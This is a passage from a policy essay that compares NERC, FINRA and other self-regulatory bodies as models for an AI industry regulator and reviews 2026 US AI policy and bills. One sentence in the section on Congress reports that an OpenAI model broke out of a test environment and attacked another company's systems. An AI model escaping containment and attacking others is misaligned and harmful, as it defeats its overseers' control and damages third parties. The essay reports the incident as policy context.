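NERC delegates most enforcement to regional bodies such as Texas RE. These bodies audit the companies with the most responsibility for the grid about every three years and others according to risk. Auditors ask for evidence that a company has met each written requirement. One requirement covers how a company grants, withdraws and periodically reviews access to sensitive information about its computer systems. INPO tries to avoid this kind of checklist. A checklist is less likely to detect weak management, but it gives a regulator something definite to enforce.

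Companies report most violations themselves, partly because NERC treats them more leniently if they do. FERC set the maximum penalty at $1,584,648 per violation per day in a January 2025 rule in the Federal Register. The maximum normally rises with inflation, but the White House budget office told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts for 2026, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026). A month-long violation of a single requirement could cost up to about $48 million. Actual penalties are usually far lower, because section 215 requires them to reflect how serious the violation was and what the company did to correct it. A penalty can take effect 31 days after NERC files it with FERC. NERC can also restrict what a company does on the grid.

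One of the largest penalties followed a blackout in south Florida in February 2008. An engineer at Florida Power & Light had switched off protective equipment at a Miami-area substation while looking for a fault. The company settled with FERC and NERC the next year for $25 million, of which $10 million went to the Treasury, $10 million to NERC and $5 million to reliability improvements. FirstEnergy had faced no such penalty from NERC for the 2003 blackout, which did far more damage.

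NERC (2025) reported that the grid's transmission system was "demonstrably more reliable and resilient", with shorter and less severe outages. Power plants, however, have become less reliable. The trade publication Utility Dive, citing NERC's 2026 assessment, reported that they were unexpectedly out of service 9.2% of the time in 2025, a rate that had rarely exceeded 8% before. Coal plants and efficient gas plants were the main cause, and most large coal units are more than 40 years old.

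The improvement in transmission is encouraging, since many of the standards concern how companies run and maintain their lines. But NERC is reporting on its own success, and better equipment would probably have reduced outages even under voluntary rules.

Major blackouts are too rare to show whether the mandatory rules made the grid more reliable. The Task Force describes five between 1965 and 2003 that each affected at least five million people, or about one every eight years. At that rate, we would expect two or three in the 19 years since the rules became enforceable. An uncontrolled cascade on that scale has happened once, in September 2011, when 2.7 million customers in southern California, Arizona and Mexico lost power. Even if the rules had changed nothing, the chance of seeing at most one such blackout would be roughly one in four.

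FERC and NERC staff found that the grid affected by the 2011 blackout had not been ready to survive the loss of a single major line. The N-1 rule, which requires that readiness, had been enforceable for four years by then, but companies were still breaking it in much the way FirstEnergy had.

### Ten years to a cold-weather standard

Critics of industry balloting complain that it is slow and produces weak standards. Their best example is from Texas, where cold weather in February 2011 disabled so many power plants that the state's grid operator had to cut off 4,000 MW of demand. FERC and NERC staff found that many owners had not prepared their plants for the cold, although state regulators had recommended it after a similar freeze in 1989. The staff made their own recommendations, and NERC published a voluntary guideline on winter preparation.

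It happened again in February 2021, on five times the scale. The grid operator cut off as much as 20,000 MW, some homes had no power for days, and more than 200 people died. Frozen equipment was the leading cause of power plant failures, followed by problems with fuel, mostly natural gas. About four-fifths of the failures from freezing happened at temperatures above the minimum that the unit was supposed to withstand.

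FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather requirements that August, which made owners prepare and maintain plans for protecting their plants from the cold. The requirements took effect in April 2023, 12 years after the first of these two freezes.

Most of this delay came before any ballot. For eight years there was no draft standard to vote on, because NERC relied on its guideline. FERC and NERC staff called for a mandatory standard only in 2019, after another cold spell caused trouble in the South in 2018. FERC could have used its power to order one in 2011, as it later did for substations, but it chose not to.

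The complaint about weakness is harder to answer. After the 2021 disaster, NERC drew up a tougher standard that required owners to ensure their plants could run at specified low temperatures. FERC approved it in February 2023 but criticized its undefined terms, broad exemptions and long deadlines. For instance, owners could avoid some of the work by citing technical or commercial constraints, which the standard did not define clearly. FERC approved a revised version in June 2024, again ordering improvements, and a third version in September 2025. Generating companies had votes on the standard and would have to pay for the heaters and insulation, so it is not surprising that the early versions were generous to them.

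By 2026, enforcement had at least become a priority. That year, Texas RE told companies that auditors would pay close attention to an emergency standard for extreme cold.

Around 2010, industry voters also rejected outright a change that FERC had ordered to a standard on how much power each line can safely carry. FERC could not impose the change, but section 215 gives it more control over NERC's procedures than over the standards, and it ordered NERC to revise its voting rules. NERC then gave its board a way to step in when voters block an order from FERC.

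The board first used this power in August 2024. FERC had set a November deadline for a standard to keep solar farms, wind farms and batteries connected during brief disturbances, and drafts had repeatedly failed to win enough votes. The board called a public technical conference, and a revised standard passed in October. The ballot is not always an obstacle, since the substation standard had met its deadline without the board's intervention. In both cases, NERC moved quickly because FERC had set a deadline.

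NERC still uses voluntary guidelines for some new problems. In May 2026, one of its working groups published a guideline on the risks from very large new electricity users, including data centers. Guidelines are much quicker to produce than standards, but the companies that ignore them will be the ones that most need to follow them, as happened in Texas in 2021.

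## How FINRA writes rules and disciplines brokers

Congress had spent almost 70 years adjusting a similar arrangement for stockbrokers when it gave NERC legal powers in 2005. The result is FINRA, which both Hassabis and Bessent took as their model for AI.

### From the Maloney Act to FINRA

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left stock exchanges largely in charge of their own members. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later that decade, wanted the government to keep a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled, cleaned" but hoped it would never have to use it. Frazier (2026) recounts this in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute.

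Many dealers traded "over the counter", outside any exchange, and had no comparable body to police them. The Maloney Act of 1938 let them form associations under the SEC's supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the next year and never had a serious rival.

Dealers did not have to join NASD, but the act gave them a strong commercial reason to. NASD could forbid its members from giving outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so a firm that stayed out paid the same prices as the public. From the 1960s, a firm could choose direct SEC supervision instead. Congress ended that option in 1983 and has generally required brokers to join an SRO since then, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot* (2026) notes.

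NASD also founded and owned the Nasdaq stock market, which gave it a business interest in the dealers it was supposed to police. It separated regulation from running the market after a price-fixing scandal among Nasdaq dealers in the 1990s, and it sold its stake in Nasdaq between 2000 and 2006. In 2007 it merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's member firms to form FINRA. Until then, many large brokers belonged to both organizations and had to deal with two rulebooks and two sets of examiners.

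### Members, money and the threat of expulsion

Federal law now requires almost every broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself, to join FINRA if it deals with the public. Individual brokers must register too. A firm that FINRA expels can't carry on as a non-member, so expulsion usually ends its business. NERC can't make a comparable threat, because disconnecting a utility from the grid would also cut off its customers. But FINRA's bans apply only to the securities business, so a barred broker can often go on to sell insurance under a state license.

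FINRA is far larger than INPO. It oversaw about 3,200 firms and more than 630,000 brokers in 2025, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Its staff shrank from about 4,200 to 3,700 that year, mainly because it paid people to leave. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1,224 million, roughly 11 times INPO's budget, and revenues of $1,623 million. About two-thirds of the revenue comes from fees based on each firm's income, trading volume and number of brokers. Most of the rest comes from charges for services such as registration and exams, and some comes from stock exchanges that hire FINRA to watch their markets.

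FINRA budgets for no income from fines and does not count them when it sets employees' pay, so its staff gain nothing by inventing violations. A worry remains that a body funded by its members' fees will be too lenient with them. FINRA returned $150 million of its members' fees for 2024 and 2025, slightly more than the fines it imposed on firms and brokers over the same two years.

### How a rule gets made

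FINRA's staff draft a new rule, usually with advice from committees of member firms, and take it to the board. Of the board's 22 seats, 11 go to public governors, ten to people from the industry and one to FINRA's chief executive. Public governors may not have significant business ties to brokers, and FINRA's bylaws require public governors to outnumber industry governors. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors but do not vote on ordinary rules, whereas grid companies can vote down a proposed rule at NERC.

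Brokers had reason to dislike one FINRA rule, which deals with firms that hire many people with bad records. FINRA published a draft for comment in May 2019. Under the draft, it would compare each firm's record of customer disputes, sanctions and ties to expelled firms every year with thresholds for firms of its size. It could label the worst firms "restricted" and make them set aside money that they could not withdraw without its permission.

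FINRA sent the rule to the SEC in November 2020. The SEC must publish a proposed rule for public comment and then has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open a longer review. With extensions, the SEC can take up to 240 days. It must approve a rule that is consistent with the securities laws, even if it would have preferred a different one. If the SEC misses the final deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC used nearly all of the available time and approved FINRA's rule in July 2021. The rule took effect in January 2022, 32 months after FINRA first asked for comments.

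Some rules take effect sooner. Fee changes and uncontroversial rules can take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. But for important rules, FINRA's process is about as slow as that of many government agencies, so these dates weaken the argument that a "FINRA for AI" would be quick.

### What Congress changed in 1975

The SEC had much less control over these bodies before 1975. NASD rules took effect unless the SEC objected, and exchanges could change many of their rules without its approval. Congress increased the SEC's control in 1975 after a wave of brokerage failures around 1970, when firms could not keep up with the paperwork from rising trading volumes, and after years of complaints about the fixed commissions that exchanges made their members charge.

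The Securities Acts Amendments of 1975 required exchanges and NASD to get the SEC's approval for most rule changes. The amendments also let the SEC "abrogate, add to, and delete from" an SRO's rules on its own initiative, after giving public notice and a chance to comment. If an SRO fails to enforce its rules, the SEC can censure it, restrict what it does, remove its officers or cancel its registration.

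The SEC's power to rewrite SRO rules has limits. In the late 1980s the SEC used it to stop exchanges from listing companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck the measure down in 1990 because it dealt with how companies govern themselves, which Congress had left mainly to the states. The SEC has rarely needed to rewrite rules, however. An SRO has good reason to ask what the SEC wants before drafting a rule, because the SEC must approve it. Frazier adds that the SEC has applied informal pressure.

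Frazier calls the result the "federalization of self-regulation", a phrase from earlier legal commentary. In his account, the SEC once held its power in reserve but now takes a direct part in regulation. The private body still does the daily work, but the government increasingly decides the rules and reviews how the body applies them.

Critics see this as indirect federal regulation, because the government can get the policy it wants through an organization that doesn't have to answer freedom of information requests or follow most of the procedures that bind a federal agency. An earlier Washington Examiner article called SROs an "administrative state inside the administrative state" and argued for abolishing them. Frazier is less critical and accepts that some of the change was justified, since these bodies can fine people and put firms out of business.

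The critics are right about the rules but overstate the SEC's control over the rest of FINRA's work. FINRA chooses which firms to examine closely, which cases to bring and how much to ask for in a settlement. Those choices largely determine how strict FINRA is in practice, and the SEC sees most of them only after they are made.

### From an examination to a federal court

FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations in 2025, enough to reach each member about once every three years. It also had more than 6,500 examinations or investigations prompted by a specific cause, such as a customer's complaint. The examiners are FINRA employees, so these are not peer reviews like INPO's.

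FINRA's members and their brokers agree to hand over documents and testify when it asks. FINRA cannot issue subpoenas, but it can bar those who refuse, a power INPO lacked at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

If the staff find a serious violation, they normally tell the firm or broker what they plan to charge and invite a response. Most cases then settle, with the accused accepting a penalty without admitting or denying the findings. A contested case goes to a panel of three, chaired by a hearing officer, who is a lawyer employed by FINRA. The other two members usually come from the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, says FINRA has the functional equivalent of administrative law judges, the officials who hear cases inside federal agencies.

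Either side can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, most of whose members come from outside the industry. The council also maintains public guidelines that give the likely range of penalties for each violation. After the council rules, the firm or broker can appeal to the SEC, which examines the facts afresh and can reduce or cancel the penalty but not increase it. The last ordinary step is a federal appeals court. After a 2024 ruling in a case brought by Alpine Securities, FINRA changed its rules on expelling a firm before the SEC reviews the case.

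The table's figures for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and those for 2025 come from its annual report for that year. For 2020 to 2024, the money column also includes disgorgement, the profits that offenders had to give up.

| Year | Firms expelled | People barred | Fines ($ million) | Repayments to customers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 246 | 60.7 | 25.2 |
| 2021 | 1 | 269 | 97.9 | 47.0 |
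| 2022 | 7 | 227 | 64.4 | 26.2 |
| 2023 | 5 | 178 | 103.2 | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 4 | 182 | 75.6 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 187 | 77.6 | 17.1 |

FINRA expelled 20 firms in six years, or about one member in a thousand each year. The threat of expulsion may work so well that FINRA seldom has to carry it out, or FINRA may be reluctant to expel firms. The table can't show which, partly because firms in serious trouble often close before FINRA expels them.

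The number of FINRA disciplinary cases has been falling. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA's own count for 2024 is higher, at 730, because it includes minor violations and cases FINRA handled for exchanges.

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, considers FINRA's fines too low. He has said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply, as Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?*. FINRA's largest fine, $57 million against the trading app Robinhood in 2021, was more than half of that year's total but only about 3% of the company's revenue.

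### What brokers' records show

The best evidence on how well this system works comes from Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*. The three economists used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to follow the 1.2 million advisers registered with FINRA at any time from 2005 to 2015. They could trace most of these advisers' careers in the industry from firm to firm.

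FINRA makes advisers disclose 23 kinds of events. In a 2016 working paper, Egan and colleagues counted six of these as misconduct, including customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award, final penalties from regulators, and job departures after allegations of wrongdoing. They excluded personal bankruptcies and complaints that were still pending or that the adviser had won. They found that 7.28% of advisers had a record of misconduct and that 0.6% added a new case in a typical year. The median settlement was $40,000, and a quarter exceeded $120,000.

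Much of the misconduct came from repeat offenders. Among registered advisers with a record of misconduct, 38% had more than one case. The economists calculated that this share would be about 6.5% if misconduct were distributed randomly among advisers. An adviser had an 11% chance of another case in the year after the first, and the chance was still around 4% five years later.

Some firms or towns might produce more complaints than others, so the economists compared advisers with colleagues at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Advisers with a record were still about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

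Employers punished advisers for misconduct. *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct* (Matvos and Seru, 2019) reports that 48% of advisers with recent misconduct left their jobs within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But roughly half of those who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year, so about three-quarters of offenders still worked there. Those who changed firms tended to take a pay cut of about 10% and to join firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records.

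Misconduct rates varied widely between firms. Nearly one in five advisers at Oppenheimer had a misconduct record, compared with fewer than one in a hundred at Morgan Stanley's main securities firm. Part of the gap comes from the type of customer, since misconduct was more common at firms that advise ordinary households. At UBS, about one in seven advisers serving individual customers had a record, compared with one in 70 in the securities business, which probably dealt mostly with institutions.

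This looks bad for FINRA, which could have barred many of these people but did not. It has recently barred a little over 200 people a year. If advisers still offend at the rate the economists measured, that is about one bar for every 18 advisers with a new case. Not all of those cases deserved a lifetime ban, and firms sometimes settle weak complaints because fighting them would cost more.

The study can't show whether a government agency would have done better, because no comparable group of American brokers worked under one at the time. About half of the misconduct disclosures came from disputes that ended in the customer's favor and only about one in six from a regulator's action, so the data mostly cover misconduct that customers noticed and complained about. FINRA also deserves credit for making this research possible, since INPO's secrecy prevents a similar study of nuclear plants.

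The rule on "restricted" firms targeted this pattern of bad brokers gathering at the same firms. FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the rule's first year, according to SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities cases. SLCG used public records to identify at least 13 firms that it thought should have received the label, Kahn reports. The rule gives a firm one chance to avoid the label by letting brokers go, so it may have had an effect even though no firm was labeled. Still, FINRA seemed slow to use a power it had spent almost three years creating.

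### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA's two most embarrassing failures were missing the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford, even though it and NASD had examined both men's brokerages for years. Madoff, who confessed in December 2008, had taken close to $20 billion from clients and invented the trades on their statements. In February 2009 the SEC accused Stanford of a fraud worth about $7 billion. His American brokers had sold certificates of deposit from a bank he owned in Antigua, promising unusually high returns.

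FINRA's board appointed a committee under Charles Bowsher, a former head of Congress's audit office, and published its report in 2009. The committee found that between 2003 and 2005 at least five sources had given credible warnings that Stanford's certificates might be a fraud. Staff had not investigated properly, partly because they doubted that certificates from a foreign bank were securities and therefore within FINRA's authority. In 2007 FINRA fined the brokerage $10,000 over misleading sales material for the certificates.

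The committee criticized FINRA less over Madoff. He ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, which the SEC oversaw, while FINRA supervised his trading business. Still, the committee thought examiners had found facts they should have followed up. It recommended better training in detecting fraud, a clear route for urgent warnings and wider legal authority over advisers. FINRA set up a fraud office that year, but Congress never gave it the authority over advisers.

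Madoff had served on NASD's board, which made the failure look worse, although the committee did not find that he had received favors. The SEC did no better. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years, and that its Fort Worth examiners had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme.

These two cases probably matter more for AI than the thousands of ordinary ones. FINRA depends heavily on customers who notice a loss and complain, but Madoff's clients were happy with their statements until the money ran out. An AI model might likewise cause a catastrophe without smaller complaints beforehand to warn inspectors. Madoff also ran his fraud in the part of the firm that FINRA's examiners had no authority to inspect. An AI body that tested only the models companies release would similarly miss the models they use only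 internally.

### Is FINRA worth copying?

FINRA's defenders first cite its expertise and funding. FINRA itself stresses that it costs taxpayers nothing and that its members help it understand new products and practices. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who wrote the Washington Examiner article, argues that an AI body could use members' fees to pay skilled evaluators, without waiting for Congress to approve funding each year, and could update its tests as models change. The point about updating is fair for tests, which do not all have to be binding rules, but it is weaker for the rules themselves, because FINRA's can take a long time to pass through the SEC.

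In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, credits self-regulation with helping American capital markets outgrow Europe's more centrally regulated ones. But the two differ in so many other ways, from pension systems to the number of languages and legal codes, that we can learn very little about FINRA from comparing them.

Critics on the left do not think a body can be tough on the firms that fund it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of putting brokerages ahead of investors, and whistleblowers have said it does little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase, according to Kahn. Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* reports that FINRA appears open to outside proposals that would give firms more opportunities to defend themselves early and make it easier to get credit for cooperating.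 These proposals could add to the critics' suspicions. They may well be fair to the firms, but they do not address fines that are too low.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), Graham Steele, a former Treasury official now at the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, would give self-regulatory bodies a narrow role. He worries that AI rules could lock in an advantage for a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Self-regulation, in a line that the Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes, can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework", but not a substitute for one.

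Frazier, on the right, would also leave punishment to the government, but he wants several specialized private bodies to do the testing, each overseen by an agency that knows the field. Despite their political differences, neither critic would let a private body make the final decision on whether a company may stay in business.

FINRA's size makes it an awkward model for AI. It has 3,200 member firms, so no single firm pays for much of its budget, and it can expel one with little notice outside the industry. Hoefer points out that an AI body would begin with only a handful of developers, and he therefore wants to stop them from deciding which models the rules cover. Expulsion would be much harder to use against them. When a small brokerage closes, its customers can move their accounts to another firm, but shutting out one of the three or four leading AI companies would disrupt a large part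 of the economy, which would give that company leverage in negotiating its penalty.

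## The government threat behind industry self-regulation

FINRA and NERC answer to federal agencies by law. INPO does not, but it works alongside the NRC, which shut down Peach Bottom after more than two years of peer pressure failed. Each of these bodies has a *government backstop*, the credible prospect that the government will act if the industry does not. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch SAFA without government oversight, so their willingness to obey its rules may depend on what they expect the federal government to do if they don't.

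### Rules that companies write and the state enforces

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed *enforced self-regulation* in 1982 and developed it with the American economist and lawyer Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). In their scheme, each company writes its own safety rules and submits them to a government agency, which approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff do most of the inspecting and must tell the agency if managers overrule them. The agency checks the compliance staff's work and can punish the company for breaking its own rules as if it had broken a government regulation.

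American coal mines already work partly this way. Each operator writes a plan to keep the mine's roof from collapsing, federal officials approve it, and inspectors can then cite the operator for not following it.

Rules like these fit the company better than general ones, and the company can revise them sooner when its technology changes. But the agency has to understand every company's rulebook, and companies have an incentive to write lenient ones. Reading the rulebooks would be manageable because there are only a few frontier developers, but judging whether the rules are strict enough would be much harder. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and penalizes them for breaking it, but no official has to approve the framework first.

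Ayres and Braithwaite arrange an agency's sanctions in a pyramid. Persuasion is at the bottom, followed by warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, license suspension and license revocation. The agency starts with persuasion, moves up if the company does not cooperate and comes back down once it does. Most cases should end near the bottom. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works better when both sides know the agency could close the company.

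In the earlier ten-firm example, a firm saved 3 a year by skipping its safety spending. If a shutdown would cost the firm 500 and it sees a 1% chance of one, its expected loss is 5, which outweighs the saving. But if closing the firm would badly hurt its customers, the firm might put the chance at only 0.5%. Its expected loss is then 2.5, and the firm again gains by skipping the spending. An agency that can only shut companies down will struggle to deter a company that the public depends on, so it needs the milder penalties as well.

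### The shadow of hierarchy

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf used the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" for negotiations in which everyone knows the state could impose its own solution. Companies in such negotiations may accept limits they would otherwise reject, because they expect a law to be worse.

Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert (2008) looked for this effect in the European plastics and paper industries and found that the prospect of legislation did much to bring about voluntary agreements. Makers of the plastic PVC, for example, signed a joint commitment in 2000, when Greenpeace was campaigning against PVC and the European Commission was considering new rules. They promised to recycle 200,000 tonnes a year by 2010, a target they exceeded, and to stop using lead as a stabilizer by 2015. The EU did not set a binding limit on lead in PVC until 2023.

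Some arithmetic shows how strong the threat has to be. Suppose a new law would cost each firm 10 a year, and that an industry body would cut the chance of such a law from 40% to 10%. The body is then worth

$$(0.4 - 0.1) \times 10 = 3$$

a year to each firm, which is the most a firm would pay for it on these grounds. If the chance of a law was only 5% to begin with, the body is worth 0.5 at most. It is also worth nothing if the law is sure to pass whatever the industry does. The threat works best when firms think a law is likely but still avoidable.

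John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) tested a similar argument on American factories. They used membership in conservation groups as a measure of how likely each state was to regulate, and found that toxic releases fell more where membership was higher. This supports the theory, although conservationists can also pressure factories through lawsuits, the press and their own purchases.

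### What happened in the chemical industry

A government threat may persuade companies to sign a promise that they then don't keep. The best-studied example is Responsible Care, a program of the American chemical industry. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required American plants to report their toxic releases to the public. The industry's main trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, following a Canadian model, and made it a condition of membership. Members had to follow codes on topics such as pollution prevention and process safety. They assessed their own progress, and the association did not penalize those that fell behind.

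Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies. They weighted each plant's reported releases by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. Members polluted more than comparable companies when the program began. Both groups improved, but members improved more slowly after joining.

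This result weakens the view that an industry's fear of the next disaster is enough to make self-regulation work. But it does not prove that Responsible Care made members worse, because companies chose whether to join. Companies with old plants or bad reputations may have been more eager to share the program's good name and also slower to clean up. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) found that Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies, whereas a forestry program that was willing to expel members attracted cleaner ones. Plants also reported their own releases, so members might look worse only because they reported more honestly.

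Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to separate the program's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. Using data on about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. But in a 2013 companion paper, they found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

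These results may be consistent. An explosion can destroy the plant and damage the whole industry's reputation, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbors. Companies therefore had much more to gain from following the safety codes than the pollution codes. For AI, this suggests that an industry body without penalties might help somewhat to prevent sudden accidents that embarrass every developer, but do little to prevent harms that fall on outsiders.

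Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep promises to police themselves. From 1993 to 2003, they followed American factories covered by the Clean Air Act. Some had made this promise under an Environmental Protection Agency program that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own violations. Factories were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had a poor compliance record.

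Short and Toffel also found that factories were less likely to keep the promise if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. A manager who signs to end an investigation may lose interest once it is over. Inspecting every company regularly seems to support self-regulation better than occasionally threatening one. This is relevant to how Washington has treated AI developers.

### What Washington did in June 2026

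The Trump administration entered 2026 with a nearly hands-off policy on AI. Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, consider the president's executive order of June 2 a notable shift. Even so, the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, promises in its opening lines not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

The order sets up a voluntary system. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners, and may consult the government on who those partners should be. An earlier draft called for 90 days. The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license or permit, according to Taft's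 *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department used an existing licensing power to restrict Anthropic's most capable model. The company had just released it in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected organizations. Commerce told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either version. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company disabled both versions for everyone.

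Officials had found vulnerabilities that they thought could allow misuse. One official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to them, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to measures that included looking for security risks and fixing them, DW reported. The White House put similar pressure on OpenAI and later relented, according to Thomas.

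The government was able and willing to take a leading AI model off the market within a day, so developers can no longer dismiss the threat as empty. But it is a poor backstop for an industry body, mainly because a company cannot easily tell how to avoid it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. No published standard covered what Anthropic should have done differently, and a developer with a perfect record at SAFA could have received the same letter.

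Export law also controls what foreigners may obtain, so it might not cover a dangerous model that a company runs internally with only American staff. Anthropic made its commitments while its product was offline, and Short and Toffel found that companies are least likely to keep commitments of this kind. However, they studied factories under the Clean Air Act, which are very different from an AI laboratory that the government is watching closely.

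That June, Washington had persuasion at the bottom of the pyramid and something close to a shutdown at the top, with very little in between. The White House has since added an accord with the industry, announced in September. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it has also given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. But this pressure depends on what one administration wants, and a fine for a specified violation would still require a law.

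### The bills in Congress

Congress began to move faster in July, after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. One response was a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It applied to companies that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put heavier duties on those that spent the most on AI (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

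None of this became law that summer. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committees but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the November elections was "essentially shut". A company planning an industry body at that time had little reason to fear action by Congress.

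The AI industry now has more reason to regulate itself. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and in early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table draws on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
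|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| **Who tests models** | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| **Main demand on developers** | Meet safety standards set by the government | Get approval before releasing a model | Undergo evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |

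The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would apply to models that companies use only internally, which export controls can miss, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require the company to keep humans in charge of its research. It also includes civil fines (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), which would fill in the middle of the pyramid.

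Hashim and colleagues see timing as the bill's biggest problem. The power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed it in July 2027, those provisions would take effect in January 2029, the month his successor takes office.

Trump may not sign a federal AI law. Consensus was still elusive in September because he opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. But Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as a formal version of what the administration already does. Trump has already taken a model off the market himself, so he may not object strongly to a law that lets him do it again. A federal law by 2028 seems quite possible but far from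 certain, and the threat of one should affect companies most when the odds are roughly like that.

States and foreign governments add to the pressure. California and New York have frontier AI laws, and Illinois's was awaiting signature when the Future of Privacy Forum published *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three with a federal draft that would have overridden some state laws for three years. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws, so developers can no longer count on Congress to remove that threat. However, the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is only $1 million per violation, a trivial amount for these companies. The European Union can impose heavier penalties. Since August 2026, its Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue and restrict the models' sale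 in Europe.

### Forestalling a law or preparing one

Companies that form an industry body under this kind of pressure may be trying to avoid a law, and many people who want a law suspect that they are. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups asked the Senate to have "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards, and dismissed the companies' recent commitments as only voluntary. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026), who wrote the MONITOR Act, compares AI with social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves and, in his view, failed. Jacobs goes further and says that "no industry gets to police itself", but nuclear operators and stockbrokers do so to some extent, alongside federal agencies.

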